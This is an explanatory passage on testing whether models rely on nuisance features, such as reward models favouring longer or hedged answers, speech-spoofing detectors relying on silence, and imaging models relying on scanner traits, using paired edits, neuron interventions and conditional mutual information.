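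Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, penalizes added words when tested on matched answers. On a general benchmark, however, it gives higher rewards to longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.267, which on its own would suggest that the model favours length. The correlation does not hold quality fixed, so it may arise because better answers on the benchmark are longer.

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When they hedged the correct answer this way, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. In a separate test, they moved the correct answer around a list of options, and the effect of position ranged from 2% to 28%.

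### When the edit changes more than the nuisance

A changed output shows reliance on the nuisance only if the edit left the task content unchanged. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) show in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* that this can be hard to check. They studied detectors of synthetic speech, which may rely on the length of the silences in a recording because that length differed between real and fake recordings in the training data. They added four seconds of silence to the fake recordings and measured the detection cost, a weighted combination of the two kinds of error.

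| Detector | Cost, unedited | Relative rise, silence at the start | Relative rise, silence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without trimming silences | 0.004 | +63.7 | +43.7 |
| Trained partly on trimmed recordings | 0.203 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that the first detector relies on silence and the second does not. The difference looks larger than it is in relative terms because the first detector started from almost no errors. In absolute terms, silence at the start raised the first detector's cost to about 0.26, while the second detector's cost rose from 0.20 to about 0.30.

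Adding four seconds of silence at the start of each recording would also push out nearly all the speech if the system keeps the beginning, because the detectors take only about 4.04 seconds of audio. Silence at the end doesn't do this, and it still raised the first detector's cost to about 0.18, so it is better evidence of reliance on silence.

Rubio and colleagues also removed all frequencies below 2 kHz from both real and fake recordings. The cost rose for all five detectors, by 3.8 to 71 times its original value. They attribute this to the loss of genuine traces of synthesis. That is plausible, but the cost would also rise if all five detectors shared a shortcut in the low frequencies.

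Editing text can also change two nuisances at once. For example, hedging an answer makes it longer. Xu and colleagues had people confirm that rewording answers for length and tone preserved their quality, but another of their edits inserts plausible academic citations. If a citation is invented, a judge has good reason to lower the score. A favourable reviewer count may be legitimate evidence, in which case it belongs in T.

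Edits can also produce inputs that no user would submit. Four seconds of silence is far longer than the silences in the detectors' training data, and a model may fail on it simply because it is unusual. A useful control is an equally unusual edit unrelated to the nuisance. If the control changes as many outputs, the original test provides little evidence about the nuisance's effect.

### Nuisances that nobody can set, or has named

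A hospital can test the effect of the scanner by scanning the same patient on two machines, but it can't change the patient's age. It could use software to make the lungs in an X-ray look older, but the edit might add signs of diseases that are common in old age. Changing the name on a loan application is easier, but this only tests whether the predictor relies on the name, not whether it relies on other information in the application that is related to the applicant's race.

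When the input is hard to edit, researchers sometimes intervene inside the model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) observed that the reward model FsfairX chose the preferred answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 77.9% when it was the shorter one. They found neurons whose activity correlated with length and other surface features, and fixed each neuron at its median value. In causal terms, they aimed to measure the effect of the answer with those neurons held constant.

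The gap hardly changed after the intervention, when the figures were 95.3% and 78.0%. Length may act mainly through other neurons, or the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer may be harder. Fixing a neuron's value can also alter task content, because a neuron correlated with length may also carry information about completeness.

A paired test can miss a nuisance that the tester hasn't thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* argues that training methods that need a list of spurious variables have the same problem, because nobody can anticipate every pattern a model might exploit. Physical pairs help a little, because rescanning a patient changes the marker, contrast, sharpness and noise together, whether or not anyone has named them. Digitally replacing the marker tests only the marker. But if the same technician took both images,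 neither test would detect that a model had switched from using the scanner to using the technician's initials.

### When to start with the archive

The observational measure is still the better first step when the records list many possible nuisances and each paired test takes a lot of time or money. An analyst can compute I(Ŷ; N | T) for the scanner, technician, department and time of day from existing predictions on real images, which avoids distortions from editing. It is also the right measure for questions about dependence itself, such as whether this year's flags differed between departments among patients with the same diagnosis.

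An analyst can use the results to choose which nuisances to test by intervention, but should read each value together with its ceiling. If the value is high, the analyst should check for missing task variables and wrong labels, then build pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance. If the value is low and the ceiling is high, testing the nuisance is less urgent, though masking remains possible. If the ceiling is low, for example because scanner and label agree in 99% of cases, the hospital should rescan some patients regardless of the value measured on its archive.
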